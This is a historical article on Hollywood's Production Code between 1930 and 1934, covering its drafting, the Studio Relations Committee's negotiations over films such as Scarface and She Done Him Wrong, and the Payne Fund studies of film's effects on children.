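# Hollywood's Production Code before strict enforcement, 1930–1934

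## The Code of 1930 and the rules for applying it

The Motion Picture Production Code was a set of moral rules for American films. The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (MPPDA), the trade association of the major film companies, ratified it on March 31, 1930, and Hollywood worked under it in one form or another until 1968. The press called it the Hays Code, after the association's president, Will Hays, and the association was known as the Hays Office. A small MPPDA office in Hollywood, the Studio Relations Committee (SRC), applied the Code for the first four years. A stricter body, the Production Code Administration, took over in July 1934. Film writers have since called the sound films released before that month "pre-Code", although most of them came out after the Code was ratified.

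Historians disagree about how well the label "pre-Code" fits. Thomas Doherty writes in *Hollywood's Censor* (2007) that the companies started violating the Code almost as soon as they adopted it. Richard Maltby argues in *The Production Code and the Hays Office* that the Studio Relations Committee applied increasingly strict standards from 1930 on, and that the events of 1934 completed a long negotiation. The dispute is partly about what the companies had agreed to do.

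### What the companies were afraid of

Hays was Postmaster General and a former chairman of the Republican National Committee when the companies hired him in 1922. The association's members came to include Paramount, Loew's (the parent of MGM), Fox, Warner Bros., RKO, Universal, Columbia and United Artists. Doherty gives the familiar account of its founding, in which a run of sex and drug scandals frightened Hollywood into hiring a respectable Presbyterian. The history of the MPPDA published by Flinders University, where Maltby and Ruth Vasey look after a digital archive of the association's files, gives far more weight to an antitrust case. In August 1921 the Federal Trade Commission accused Famous Players-Lasky of monopolizing the first-run theaters, the large city houses that showed new films first.

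The big companies made films, distributed them and owned many of the best theaters. They most feared that a court or legislature would apply the antitrust laws strictly and break those three businesses apart. They had reason to fear this, since in January 1930 a federal judge found MPPDA members guilty of conspiring to impose an illegal uniform contract on theaters. Exhibitors Herald-World, in *Academy Active on How Best To Make Code of Ethics Work* (1930), reported their appeal on the same page as the new Code.

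Maltby argues that the industry put so much effort into film morals because the majors could make concessions there without giving up any theaters. Independent theater owners were fighting the majors over block booking, the practice of selling films in groups so that an exhibitor had to take the unwanted ones to get the wanted ones. When local people complained about a film, the owner could blame block booking, which turned a dispute over contracts into one over decency, a subject the public cared much more about. This is an inference about motive, but outsiders drew a similar one. According to a US government monograph, *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), the association aimed to keep films just decent enough to ward off new censorship.

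Censorship was still a real expense. Chicago passed the first film ordinance in 1907. In 1915 the Supreme Court held in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* that films were a business like other spectacles and not part of the press, which left states free to censor them before release. Seven states ran censor boards in the 1920s. Sources disagree on the number of city boards. Motion Picture Herald counted 133 in the United States and Canada in 1934, while Doherty puts the figure above 250. Maltby estimates that territories under official censorship produced more than 60 percent of domestic sales and nearly all foreign sales. A magazine writer in 1929, probably working from Hays's statistics, said that a third of the American audience lived under censorship. Both figures could be right if the censored territories held a large share of the big, expensive city theaters.

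Boards seldom banned anything outright. According to *The Voice Squad*, a chapter on censorship and the coming of sound, the New York board viewed 2,543 subjects in the year to June 1929 and rejected eight. The cuts that boards ordered caused more trouble. Silent films were easy to trim, but early sound often played from discs synchronized with the picture, and a cut put the two out of sync. After Chicago ordered cuts in four reels of *Don Juan* in 1926, Warner Bros. had to rescore and rerecord about forty minutes of film. Paramount's distributors in Ohio handled one set of cuts, in *The Wild Party*, by running black film while Clara Bow's voice continued. The companies argued in court that the boards had no power over speech, but Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled against them in February 1929.

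That year about 7,500 theaters, more than half of those in the country, installed sound equipment. Producers now wanted firmer guidance on what they could safely film. They also wanted more freedom, since dialogue let characters discuss subjects that silent films could hardly address.

### The earlier lists

The association had already tried two milder schemes. In 1924 Hays set up "the Formula", under which member companies checked books and plays for suitability before filming them. *The motion picture industry* (1933) records that Carl Milliken, the MPPDA's secretary, credited such consultations with stopping about 200 popular books and plays after the companies had signed production contracts. Milliken's job was to argue that official censorship was unnecessary, so his figure may not be impartial.

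The second scheme was a list called the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls". In June 1927 Colonel Jason Joy, who headed the SRC, read the Hollywood producers several hundred examples of material that censors had objected to. A committee under Irving Thalberg, the head of production at MGM, condensed these into the list. Its cautions, reprinted alongside the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *The 1930 Production Code* (1930), ranged from surgical operations to lustful kissing, "particularly when one character or the other is a 'heavy'". Joy could only advise studios to follow the list, and his best argument was that they would save money by not shooting scenes that Ohio's censors would cut anyway.

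Joy had come to the job from the association's public relations work, and he preferred persuasion. He ran the SRC until September 1932, when James Wingate, previously the director of the New York censor board, replaced him. The office was small for the number of films Hollywood made. *The Voice Squad* says Joy had about half a dozen assistants in 1928. *The motion picture industry* says the committee had sixteen members in 1929, each representing a studio, so the sixteen were probably the studios' delegates and the half dozen Joy's own staff. Maltby's figures imply that Hollywood made roughly 2,500 features between 1930 and 1934, or about ten a week.

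### Thalberg's draft and Lord's

In September 1929, while Protestant papers and independent exhibitors were attacking the association, Hays and Joy began to discuss revising the 1927 list. Thalberg wrote a set of principles on behalf of a three-man subcommittee of producers. He began by arguing that reformers exaggerated the moral influence of films. A commercial film existed to entertain, he wrote, and nobody should judge it as education or as a sermon. He held that audiences rejected whatever fell too far below or rose too far above their own standards, so the public shaped films much more than the reverse. He was willing to keep the old "Don'ts" and, in borderline cases, to add "compensating moral values", meaning scenes of punishment, regret or reform to offset the wrongdoing elsewhere in the story.

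Martin Quigley, a Catholic layman who published the *Exhibitors Herald-World*, was working on a very different document in Chicago. He opposed government censorship but thought the industry needed a written moral philosophy. Doherty traces the project to a priest's fury at *The Trial of Mary Dugan*, a talkie about a kept woman on trial for murder, which the Chicago board had restricted to adults, then banned, then passed. Quigley recruited Father Daniel Lord, a Jesuit who had advised Cecil B. DeMille on *The King of Kings*, to write the text.

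Lord believed that films affected people more powerfully than books or plays, because they were vivid, went everywhere and reached everyone at once, including children and criminals. He worried especially about small towns. He therefore concluded that films should not only avoid harm but also improve mankind by presenting good characters to admire.

Maltby points out that the two men had different audiences in mind. Thalberg was thinking of the adults who filled the first-run theaters, where the majors earned 70 percent of their revenue. Lord was thinking of children, who made up little of that audience but often went to neighborhood and small-town theaters. The industry sold the same films to both groups, and a film that suited the adults could appall the children's guardians.

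Joy spent January 1930 seeking a compromise. His draft agreed with Lord that every picture should uphold good and condemn evil. But he wanted to judge the tone of the whole film rather than single incidents, accepted compensating moral values, and thought studios might make some films for children and others for a smaller, more discriminating public. Quigley rejected the compromise and called Lord to Los Angeles to present the Catholic draft to the producers on February 10. A week later Lord left town convinced that they had accepted it.

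They had accepted a shorter version. A producers' committee condensed the draft into a list of rules, and Lord and Hays reworked Lord's moral arguments into a separate paper, the "Reasons", which the association left out when it published the Code. Both sides also agreed to hide the Catholic role. In April 1930 Exhibitors Herald-World, Quigley's paper, credited the original draft to Thalberg, B. P. Schulberg of Paramount, Jack Warner and Sol Wurtzel of Fox. Given the secrecy, that report is poor evidence of who wrote it. Doherty gives the main credit to Quigley and Lord, while Maltby treats the text as a failed compromise among several voices. Maltby's account fits the surviving drafts better.

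### What the Code forbade

The rules opened with three General Principles. Films must not lower the moral standards of their viewers, and so must never put the audience's sympathy on the side of crime or sin. They must present correct standards of life, as far as drama and entertainment allow. They must not ridicule the law, "natural or human", or make viewers sympathize with breaking it. Lord used "natural law" to mean the principles of right and justice that conscience dictates to everybody.

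The Code then set out "Particular Applications" under twelve headings, which David P. Hayes (2009) reproduces in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*. Some rules flatly banned studios from showing drug trafficking, forced prostitution, "sex perversion", childbirth, complete nudity, or sexual relations between black and white people. Studios also could not use clergymen, as clergymen, for comedy or villainy. Other rules depended on judgment. A plot could include adultery if the film did not treat it explicitly, justify it, or make it attractive. Characters in American settings could drink if the plot or proper characterization required it. Films could show safe-cracking, but not in enough detail to teach it. Studios had to treat bedrooms with "good taste and delicacy".

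Two honest people could agree on how to apply the nudity rule but easily disagree over whether a film had made adultery attractive, and the Code didn't explain how its general principles bore on its particular rules. The idea of compensating moral values made this worse. Suppose a woman takes a rich lover, enjoys herself for an hour and ends the film alone and sorry. On Thalberg's view, the ending makes up for what came before. But Lord had warned in the "Reasons" that later punishment is no cure if the audience remembers only the joy of the sin. A studio could therefore defend the film and Lord could condemn it, both in good faith, and the association had not published the "Reasons", which supported Lord's position.

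### What a studio had to do

Another document, the Resolution for Uniform Interpretation, set out the procedure, and the association kept it secret too. Hayes reproduces the version the MPPDA amended in June 1934, which differs from the 1930 version on the most important points. Maltby and Doherty are the best guides to the 1930 terms, though their accounts differ in places.

Studios could send scripts to the SRC for advice on the Code and on what the censor boards were likely to cut, but they did not have to submit scripts or follow the advice. Joseph Breen, a Chicago publicist and ally of Quigley who would later run the Production Code Administration, wanted a board to rule on scripts before producers accepted them. He said so in a letter to a priest in October 1929, before the Code existed, but he did not get such a board in 1930.

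According to Doherty, producers on paper had to submit every finished picture to the SRC before the negative went to the laboratory for printing. Maltby mentions compulsory approval of release prints only as part of a tightening in September 1931. The accounts are compatible if the 1930 rule required studios to submit films but not to wait for approval, though that is a guess. Either way, the SRC's first real right to review a picture came when the studio had the most to lose by making changes. The studio had already paid for the sets and actors, and a change could mean rewriting and reshooting.

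If the SRC found a violation, the company had to make the changes; Joy could not cut the film himself. Neither historian reports any penalty for a company that refused; the certificate and the fine came only in 1934. A producer who disagreed could formally appeal to a jury of other producers.

Maltby describes this jury as the heads of production of all the member companies, with the final say on whether a film met the Code. Doherty describes a more elaborate process, in which appeals went to a fifteen-member committee of the Association of Motion Picture Producers, the MPPDA's sister body in Hollywood. The secretary picked three members to hear the case, none of them from the studio that had made the film. A producer who lost could appeal once more, to the MPPDA's board of directors in New York. Doherty is probably right about this second appeal, because the history from Flinders University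 says that abolishing the jury in 1934 left the board as the only route of appeal, so that route must have existed before.

Doherty calls the jury a kangaroo court. A producer who judged a rival's film would need a favor from that rival the next month, and in September 1930 *Variety* was already describing the panel as "a fixing bureau" for restoring material that the SRC had ordered out. But producers also had a reason to restrain a rival whose film might lead to new censor boards for the whole industry. Knowing who sat on the jury is not enough to tell which motive prevailed.

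Quigley distrusted the arrangement. He thought the association had avoided any commitment that anyone could later hold the producers to, and so had let them sign a document they could evade. For Hays, self-regulation meant that the companies should answer for the films they made. Maltby adds that Hays was cautious about promising enforcement in public partly because he doubted the producers' intentions, and just as much because nobody had yet worked out how to apply such general rules to actual scripts.

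Block booking may have been a further reason for caution. Harrison's Reports (1930), a weekly for theater owners, suspected that the producers had meant the Code as a "harmless document", but welcomed it anyway. Its editor, P. S. Harrison, told small-town exhibitors to watch for films that broke the new rules and to refuse them. If the distributor sued, a local jury would decide what the Code meant, and Harrison doubted that any jury would side with the producer. A firm public promise to enforce the Code would have made that argument much stronger.

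## What the committee's records show, film by film

The 1930 rules left most decisions to bargaining, and written records of much of it survive. The SRC kept a file on each project it handled, as did its successor. In 1983 the industry's trade association gave the files, which cover nearly twenty thousand projects over forty years, to the Margaret Herrick Library in Beverly Hills. According to a library guide from Carleton College, the files normally contain letters between studio and staff, as well as letters from censor boards, theater owners and religious groups.

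The catalogue adlr.link lists the contents of one Warner Bros. file. In September 1932 Joy told Darryl Zanuck, the studio's head of production, that a script met the Code, but he wanted one "injected" sex scene removed because such scenes made the necessary ones harder to defend to censors. The file also holds a staff member's review from January 1933, censors' reports, and a 1936 letter in which Breen refused to let the studio reissue the film without cuts.

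The association microfilmed its general correspondence in 1965 and threw away the originals. Several reels later went missing, and Flinders University says that Maltby's copies are now the only ones left of most of the material.

A historian can learn from such files what the SRC asked for in each draft and who gave way, but the files are a poor guide to how typical a film was. Maltby (2003) complains in *More Sinned Against than Sinning* that one influential account of the period rests on about 25 films, or one percent of Hollywood's output. His complaint applies to the famous case files too. A film that caused no trouble probably left a thin file, and historians seldom write about it. Nearly all the films discussed below caused trouble.

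### Which studios cooperated

At first the studios routinely and voluntarily sent in their scripts, but within a few months some had stopped. Maltby finds that a company's cooperation depended on its head of production, and that companies listened to Joy more if they relied more on neighborhood and small-town theaters. Paramount cooperated fully under B. P. Schulberg. So did Universal, although Joy worried about the taste of its young production head, Carl Laemmle Jr. Thalberg used Joy's great respect for him to decide film by film how much advice MGM would take. By October 1930 Joy was unhappy with three companies. Fox had disregarded his advice on *Oh for a Man*, while Warner Bros. and its subsidiary First National sent him no scripts or prints.

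The association claimed after the Code's first year that only a dozen films had drawn more than scattered criticism, but it was judging its own work. The drop in cuts by the censor boards, which Maltby puts at 30 to 50 percent by late 1931, is better evidence because the boards were independent of the association and were growing stricter at the time.

Joy accepted immorality on screen, but he wanted studios to show it in a way that let experienced viewers draw conclusions that would mean nothing to innocent ones. He thought the boards' fussing over small details got in the way. As he got better at removing single lines and gestures, critics objected more to the stories themselves. After a run of films about kept women, including *Illicit* and *The Easiest Way*, Wingate, then still New York's chief censor, demanded to know whether the SRC had changed its standards. Father Lord wrote in April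 1931 that the studios had dealt with the offending scenes and words, but that their films now discussed divorce, free love and the double standard, subjects he considered dangerous however cleanly a studio treated them.

Joy's staff also had trouble predicting what would offend. In early 1931 they passed *Dracula* without expecting much objection, but the women's and educational groups that previewed films for the association condemned it. The film then made a lot of money. As the Depression cut into ticket sales, companies needed quick returns, which came from the big first-run theaters. The films most likely to fill those theaters were often the ones reformers cited as proof that Hollywood was ignoring the Code.

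### The gangster films

*The Doorway to Hell* and *Little Caesar* started a short cycle of gangster films that drew on newspaper coverage of Al Capone. The SRC never received a script of *Little Caesar*. *The Most Harsh and Frank Gangster Picture We Have Ever Had* (Alonge, 2020) repeats the historian Gregory Black's explanation that production began before the companies adopted the Code. A simpler explanation is that First National, which made the film, was not sending Joy any scripts in 1930, when submitting them was still voluntary.

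Gangster films drew loud protests in the spring of 1931. Critics said the films turned gangsters into heroes for boys, and the association replied that they deterred crime. Many towns set up new censor boards. Legislators in New York City, Atlantic City and Salem, Oregon, introduced bills aimed at gangster pictures, though most failed. Inside the association, officials grumbled that censors were holding up films that would have passed easily two years earlier.

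In September 1931 the association began requiring studios to submit scripts and get the SRC's approval for release prints. If the producers' jury overruled Joy, he could now appeal to the MPPDA's board in New York. The producers' association in Hollywood also resolved to make no more gangster films, the first time it had tried to stop a whole type of picture.

Howard Hughes had just finished the gangster film *Scarface*, which Howard Hawks directed from a script mainly by Ben Hecht. It followed Capone's career closely enough that anyone from Chicago would recognize it. The *Scarface* entry in Turner Classic Movies' film database traces the negotiations through the case file from January 1931.

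Hughes's company submitted a script in May. The Hays Office's consultant, a psychologist named Carleton Simon, wanted the Italian mother made more virtuous, the lawyer less obviously Jewish, and the gangsters' dealings with City Hall removed. Hughes largely agreed but resisted changes to the violence. Joy wanted the hero, Tony Camonte, to die a coward. In July Hays wrote that the script was plainly "not within the Code", but filming went ahead. In August the staff guessed that only about half the country's theaters would be able to show the film.

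The staff saw a rough cut on September 8. Two weeks later Hughes agreed to spend $25,000 and four days on a new ending in which Tony loses his nerve. Hawks added about ten passages arguing for gun control, and the filmmakers wrote a foreword with Joy's assistant, Lamar Trotti. Trotti joked that all it lacked was a high school marching on to sing "America". By then Joy had watched the film twenty times and said it still moved him.

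Neither the MPPDA's board nor the New York censors were satisfied. In October Hughes's company shot another ending, in which the state tries and hangs Tony. Paul Muni, the star, had already left for a play, so a double took his place. Hays asked for more changes in November, including a new title. The December version met the association's demands, but in February 1932 Wingate's board in New York rejected it too.

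Hughes then showed the critics his original cut, and they loved it. Alonge describes what followed as a victory for Hughes, with the Hays Office giving in, letting him keep the title and accepting an ending in which the police shoot Tony. The details in TCM suggest something more like a draw. The film that opened in New Orleans on March 31 was the heavily revised December version with the September ending, which Joy had made Hughes shoot. New York relented in May, and audiences there saw the hanging. Maltby counts four reconstructions in all.

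Joy got most of his leverage over Hughes from United Artists and New York's censors. The Code alone hadn't forced Hughes to do any of this. United Artists, which distributed the film and belonged to the association, promised Hays that it would release only the December version, though it later helped arrange the compromise. New York's censors could legally bar the film from the country's richest market.

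The SRC's staff disliked Tony's protective love for his sister because it made him likable, so they got the filmmakers to turn it into jealousy. Alonge found only one document in the file that uses the word "incest", and he speculates that the staff tolerated the theme because it made a criminal more repulsive. If he's right, the SRC strengthened one of the film's most shocking elements.

### The sex films and the producers' jury

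Joy wrote to Breen in December 1931 that, with gangsters off limits, the studios would almost inevitably turn to sex. Many of the new films kept to the letter of the Code. In *Safe in Hell*, which Joy's side found sordid, the heroine finally gives up her life to save her virtue. But punishing a heroine did little to reduce the stars' appeal. A reviewer of *Possessed*, in which Joan Crawford plays a kept woman, reported that a girl in the next seat had said she would live with Clark Gable "under any conditions".

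Anita Loos wrote MGM's *Red-Headed Woman* as a comedy in which Jean Harlow's character sleeps her way up the social ladder and ends the film unpunished and living in luxury. Joy called the script Thalberg showed him the worst ever. He feared that other studios would accuse the SRC of favoring MGM and then try to outdo the film.

Paramount's policy changed more sharply than any other studio's. By 1932 the company had a $21 million deficit. Emanuel Cohen, who replaced Schulberg, decided to drop its conservative policy and be as daring as possible. Under Cohen the studio made *A Farewell to Arms*, bought William Faulkner's novel *Sanctuary*, and signed Mae West.

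When Hays complained in August about pressure for sex pictures, Joseph Schenck, the head of United Artists, told him that the people who still bought tickets had no interest in "namby-pamby subjects". If the association tried to make producers obey the Code in full, Schenck said, they would abandon it, even if every state then set up a censor board. Schenck had sided with Hays against Hughes six months earlier.

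Joy had by then accepted a job at Fox. In his farewell report in September, he warned Hays that, of 111 pictures in production, 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit sex. That is a little over a fifth of the total, and presumably a larger share of the big films. Joy was counting films by subject and did not claim that all 24 violated the Code. Although he had applied the Code since 1930, he was still unsure whether films such as *Blonde Venus* broke it. In these films a woman sells herself to help her child or husband, and the audience seems meant to conclude that adultery is wrong except in her case.

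In October, Gerard Donnelly conceded in the Jesuit weekly *America* that *Possessed* and *Back Street* contained no objectionable line or suggestive scene. He still ranked them among the most vicious films of the season because they made viewers approve of the heroines' conduct, an objection that cutting more lines would not have met.

In December the producers' jury heard the case of *A Farewell to Arms*, adapted from Ernest Hemingway's novel about a wartime love affair. Paramount argued that the quality of the book excused a technical breach, and the jury agreed. Breen and Quigley concluded that they had to get rid of the jury.

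Breen had moved to Hollywood in January 1932 to handle the association's publicity. His letters from that year are the strongest evidence for the claim that nobody took the Code seriously, but he was biased. He wrote to a Jesuit editor that important people in the industry laughed at the Code as a trick for fooling churchgoers. He despised the producers, wrote about them in viciously antisemitic terms, and was trying to persuade his Catholic correspondents to take action against the studios. The scripts and letters in the case files show that studios sometimes ignored the Code and at other times spent substantial sums to satisfy it.

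### *She Done Him Wrong*

Mae West's play *Diamond Lil* is about a Bowery saloon singer in the 1890s who sets out to seduce a Salvation Army officer. In January 1930, Joy talked Universal out of hiring West. The association barred the play under the Formula, its procedure for vetting books and plays. TCM's *She Done Him Wrong* gives the dates on which Paramount got around the ban.

In October 1932 Paramount announced that it would film the play anyway. It offered to call the picture *Diamond Lady* or *Diamonds*, but on October 19 Hays wrote to Adolph Zukor, the company's president, that a new title was not enough. On Hays's orders, Wingate refused even to comment on the script. On November 21 Carl Milliken, the association's secretary, told Cohen that he could not film the story without the MPPDA board's approval. Cohen started shooting four days later. Hays threatened to stop the production,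 but on November 28 the board let it continue, provided the film obeyed the Code and the publicity never mentioned the play.

The board consisted of the heads of the member companies. Maltby reports that Hays saw Paramount's defiance as a threat to the cooperation among companies that the association depended on. Stopping a film already in production would have cost a struggling member a lot of money, and the other members had films of their own to protect. Whatever its reasons, the board gave way within a week of Milliken's warning.

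Once the board had consented, the SRC negotiated over the film as usual. The studio changed the villains' business from forced prostitution to counterfeiting and turned the Salvation Army man into a worker at an unnamed mission. It also reduced the number of men in the heroine's past. Wingate advised Paramount to play up the comedy so that exaggeration would soften the offensive parts. West welcomed the advice because it gave her a reason to restore jokes a co-writer had removed. When the Hays Office asked her to tone down the references to old lovers, she invented a maid who already knew about them, and the two women hinted at them in conversation. This was close to the indirect method Joy had recommended.

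Wingate saw the finished film on January 9, 1933. He asked for a line making clear that the girls the gang sent away were becoming pickpockets and burglars, and he told Hays that the story had "at least feeble elements of regeneration". Paramount released it later that month. In February another association official objected to the song "A Guy What Takes His Time". Hays then ordered distributors throughout the United States and Canada to cut about a hundred feet (a little over a minute) from one reel, including most of the song's verses.

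Sidney Kent, the president of Fox, protested to Hays that the film was worse for the industry than *Red-Headed Woman* and that he couldn't understand how the SRC had let it through. According to TCM, the film cost $200,000 and returned $2 million in the United States. By August an MPPDA official was defending it to a Philadelphia newspaper, pointing out that theaters had brought it back 6,000 times. Two years later Breen, who read the same Code far more strictly than Wingate, refused to let Paramount reissue the film because it broke the Code so completely that he couldn't in conscience approve it.

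That season, Fox's *State Fair*, a Will Rogers comedy, drew more complaints than any film since *The Birth of a Nation* was reissued with sound in 1930. It was a family picture apart from one bedroom scene, which implied that a farmer's son had slept with a city girl. Parents had brought their children to see Rogers and were not expecting the kind of material that audiences knew to expect from Mae West.

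### The tightening of 1933

Hays called an emergency meeting of the board on the evening of March 5, 1933, when the country's banks were closing and the film companies were widely thought to be near bankruptcy. He argued that the industry could not ask for lower taxes, or fend off federal control, if the public believed that films did harm. The board signed a "Reaffirmation of Objectives" that committed the companies to higher standards. In April its members traveled to California, where Hays warned the producers that if they kept evading the Code he would go to their bosses in New York, then to the bankers and stockholders, and finally to the public.

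The SRC's letters changed at once. A studio official told his producers that the SRC used to recommend changes but now called things "inadmissible". In April Wingate wrote to RKO insisting that *Bed of Roses*, a Constance Bennett picture, show retribution and regeneration to offset its apparent glorification of an unscrupulous adventuress.

Warner Bros. had nearly finished *Baby Face* when the new policy began. Barbara Stanwyck plays Lily, who sleeps her way up through a bank after a cobbler who reads Nietzsche advises her to use men as they have used her. UCLA Film & Television Archive's *Baby Face* recounts that the Library of Congress found an uncensored print in 2004, so historians can check what the studio changed. Breen wrote new advice for the cobbler, who now tells Lily to be clean and strong. The studio dubbed it over shots taken from behind the actor's shoulder, and Senses of Cinema's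 *Baby Face* notes that the join is easy to notice. The studio also cut Lily's seduction of a railroad brakeman.

The ending changed more than once. In the original script, Lily refuses to give up her jewels to save her husband, the bank's president. He kills himself, and she keeps the money. In the released version, quoted in *I See a Dark Theater*, a bank official reports that the couple have no money and that the husband is working as a laborer in Pittsburgh. The film then cuts to a steel mill.

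The Reaffirmation may not fully explain why Warner Bros., which had once sent Joy nothing, was now cooperating. The New York market was also at stake, as it had been with *Scarface*. Emanuel Levy notes that New York's censors rejected the original in April and approved the revised version in June. *These Amazing Shadows* (2011) describes the polite note that Warner Bros. sent in between, on May 19, with a list of its "eliminations."

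Paramount's adaptation of Faulkner's *Sanctuary* was a harder case. In the novel, an impotent gangster rapes a judge's daughter with a corncob. Paramount had paid Faulkner $6,000 for the rights, according to Immortal Ephemera, but the Hays Office would not let the studio use the title. A defender of the project told Harrison's Reports that Wingate had approved the script and that it kept so little of the objectionable material that it was "not SANCTUARY". The SRC still held up the finished film for extensive revisions. It was released in May as *The Story of Temple Drake*, and Criterion's *The Story of Temple Drake* quotes advertising that called it suitable for adult minds only. The new title probably didn't hide the film's source from many people.

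RKO's *Ann Vickers*, from Sinclair Lewis's bestseller about a woman who flouts convention, can be compared fairly directly with Paramount's *A Farewell to Arms*, since both came from admired novels. Paramount had won its case in December 1932 by pointing to the quality of the book. In the summer of 1933, Breen called the *Ann Vickers* script "vulgarly offensive" and insisted on a clear line between right and wrong. RKO changed the plot drastically and downgraded the production. Maltby judges that the revisions left the film contradicting itself.

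Wingate was the SRC's director in this period, but he never got on with the studio heads, and he fussed over details while Catholic critics objected to whole themes. Breen was more useful to the companies because he could suggest practical ways to fix a troubled film, which protected the money they had already spent. In August 1933 Hays borrowed Joy back from Fox to watch the films' overall tone and left Wingate to deal with what the censor boards might cut. Breen gave up his publicity work and became, in effect, responsible for everything the SRC did, though Wingate kept the title of director. Breen got the worst material out of Mae West's next film, *I'm No Angel*. He would rather have stopped Paramount from making it at all, but he thought that would take pressure from outside the industry.

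## The critics and the Payne Fund studies

Critics outside the industry had been attacking it for four years by the time Breen wanted their help. Most were Protestants, and they were asking for federal regulation, which neither Breen nor Hays wanted. In June 1929 *The Churchman*, a liberal Episcopalian journal, accused Hays of serving as a smoke screen for "shrewd Hebrews" who cared only about the box office. It also alleged that the MPPDA kept prominent people in churches, schools and civic groups on retainer to protect the producers. Much of the Protestant press took up the campaign, including the widely read *Christian Century*.

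Maltby argues that provincial Protestants saw the cinema as an alien, largely Jewish business that was taking away small towns' control over what their children watched. He adds that many of the loudest critics knew the films mainly from advertisements. Independent theater owners, whose own grievance was block booking, joined in. Their trade association, Allied States, insisted that only federal regulation could bring decent films to Main Street.

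Women's and parents' groups were on better terms with the industry. *Motion Pictures in Education in the United States* (1934) lists the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Daughters of the American Revolution and the California Congress of Parents and Teachers among the organizations whose committees previewed films and told members which were suitable for families. This advice could keep a child out of a theater, but it came too late to affect what the studios made. According to the same article, three years of the Code had done little to quiet complaints about the moral tone of films. By Maltby's count, nearly forty church and educational organizations had called for federal regulation of the industry by the end of 1932.

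### The Council and its researchers

William Short, a Congregationalist minister, ran the body that became the Motion Picture Research Council. In the summer of 1928 he approached W. W. Charters, an education researcher at Ohio State University. As Charters recalls in *A Technique for Studying a Social Problem*, the Council's members already feared that films were harming children, but their evidence consisted of opinions, anecdotes, statistics and resolutions that anybody could dispute. Short wanted scientists to replace it with facts.

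That autumn a group of academics met the Council in Columbus, Ohio. The Council's members spent three days describing the problem, and the academics noticed how strongly they felt about it. The Payne Fund, a foundation interested in what shapes young people's lives, agreed to pay for the research. Psychologists, sociologists and educators from seven universities carried it out between 1929 and 1932.

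In an account that Thrasher printed in his *Editorial* to a journal issue on the research, Short stresses the scientists' independence. The Fund deposited the money with their universities so that they could draw on it without the Council's permission. The scientists criticized each other's work once a year but could not dictate conclusions. These were real safeguards, but they did not stop the Council from publicizing whichever findings it liked best.

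One early question was how many children went to the movies. *Minds Made by the Movies*, Kellogg's 1933 digest of the findings, reports that the MPPDA put children at 5 to 8 percent of the audience. The researchers estimated that children and adolescents made up 36 percent of 77 million weekly admissions. Including adolescents may explain part of the gap. A survey of more than 35,000 young people between eight and nineteen found that they went about once a week on average. These findings supported Father Lord's worry about who was watching, even if the first-run theaters that mattered most to the major studios drew mainly adults.

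### What Dale counted

Edgar Dale, also of Ohio State, analyzed the films' content. *The Content of Films*, a chapter in J. P. Mayer's *Sociology of film* (1946), describes his three methods. He first sorted 1,500 features by main theme, 500 each from 1920, 1925 and 1930, nearly everything the major companies released in those years. He worked from written plot summaries, so he could tell what a film was about but not how it treated the subject.

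Kellogg gives the result most often repeated at the time. Crime, sex and love were the themes of 82 percent of the films in 1920, 88 percent in 1925 and 72 percent in 1930, when another 9 percent went into a new group for mystery and war. These totals are flawed because they count every innocent romance together with films about gangsters and kept women.

For the second method, trained observers watched 115 films from 1929, 1930 and 1931 and filled in a long schedule. Dale had wanted to give more weight to hits, but he couldn't get reliable box-office figures, so he chose films at random in rough proportion to each company's output. His observers counted 449 crimes, including 43 that failed. Two thirds of the films showed drinking, though Prohibition was still in force. Kellogg reports 71 violent deaths in 45 of the films, while The Spectator's *Children and the Cinema* gives the number of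 films as 54, so one of them probably swapped the digits.

The third and most thorough method covered 40 films. Observers studied each dialogue script, took notes in the theater and then wrote out the whole film as a narrative. Dale used these narratives to trace what happened to 57 criminals who committed 62 crimes. The law dealt with relatively few of them. Twenty-two suffered some punishment outside the law, often from other gangsters, and in 17 cases the punishment was mainly accidental. Fifteen crimes went unpunished. Kellogg's categories add up to more than 62, so some cases must appear twice.

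Dale also judged the characters' goals and found only 9 percent socially desirable. He complained that children would rarely see characters on screen with the aims of people like Pasteur, Socrates or Jane Addams, a standard that most novels and plays would also fail. But *The Content of Films* credits him with recognizing the main limit of his work, which is that no one can predict a film's effect on an audience from a description of its content.

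### Attitudes before and after a film

Ruth Peterson and L. L. Thurstone, psychologists at the University of Chicago, tested directly whether films changed children's attitudes. In *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, they describe measuring schoolchildren's attitudes, usually waiting a week or two, giving them free tickets to a film, and measuring again the next morning. They went through publicity material for 600 to 800 films to find ones that seemed likely to change opinions. Their results therefore show what a well-chosen film could do, but are much weaker evidence of the effects of ordinary moviegoing.

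The experiment with *Four Sons*, a war film friendly to ordinary Germans, shows the method. In April 1930 Peterson and Thurstone asked 133 children in Genoa, Illinois, to mark statements about Germans with a check or a cross. Each statement had a hidden value, from 0.5 for "Germans are superior to any other nationality" to 12.3 for the most hostile. A child's score was the median value of the statements he or she accepted. After the film, the group's mean fell from 5.66 to 5.28, a small shift in the Germans' favor but 5.4 times the "probable error", the difference that chance alone would exceed half the time.

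*The Birth of a Nation* had the largest effect. Peterson and Thurstone showed the 1915 film, with its new soundtrack, to 434 children in Crystal Lake, Illinois, a town with no black residents. The children became much more hostile to black people, a shift of 25.5 times the probable error.

| Film | Children tested | Shift in mean score the day after | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Four Sons* | 133 | 0.38 in favor of Germans | 123% of the effect left after 6 months |
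| *The Birth of a Nation* | 434 | 1.48 against black people | 62% left after 5 months |
| *Son of the Gods* | 117 of the original 230 | 1.31 in favor of the Chinese | 62% left after 5 months |
| *The Criminal Code* | 276 | 0.50 toward leniency for criminals | 78% left after 9 months |
| *All Quiet on the Western Front* | 214 | 0.68 against war | Reversed after 8 months |
| *Alibi* | 352 | 0.07 toward leniency, not significant | None reported |
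| *The Valiant* | 501 | 0.05 against execution, not significant | None reported |

The later tests covered fewer children, since some had left school. Peterson and Thurstone suggest that the effect of *Four Sons* lasted in Genoa because the town had no regular movie theater, so the children probably talked about the film for months. Eight months after seeing *All Quiet on the Western Front*, the children of Paxton, Illinois, favored war more than they had before. The psychologists could not explain this, but suspected some other propaganda. A comparison group of similar children who had not seen the film would have helped them find out, but they had none. The lack of a comparison group also leaves some doubt about the other long-term figures, though it is hard to imagine what else could have changed Crystal Lake so much in a week.

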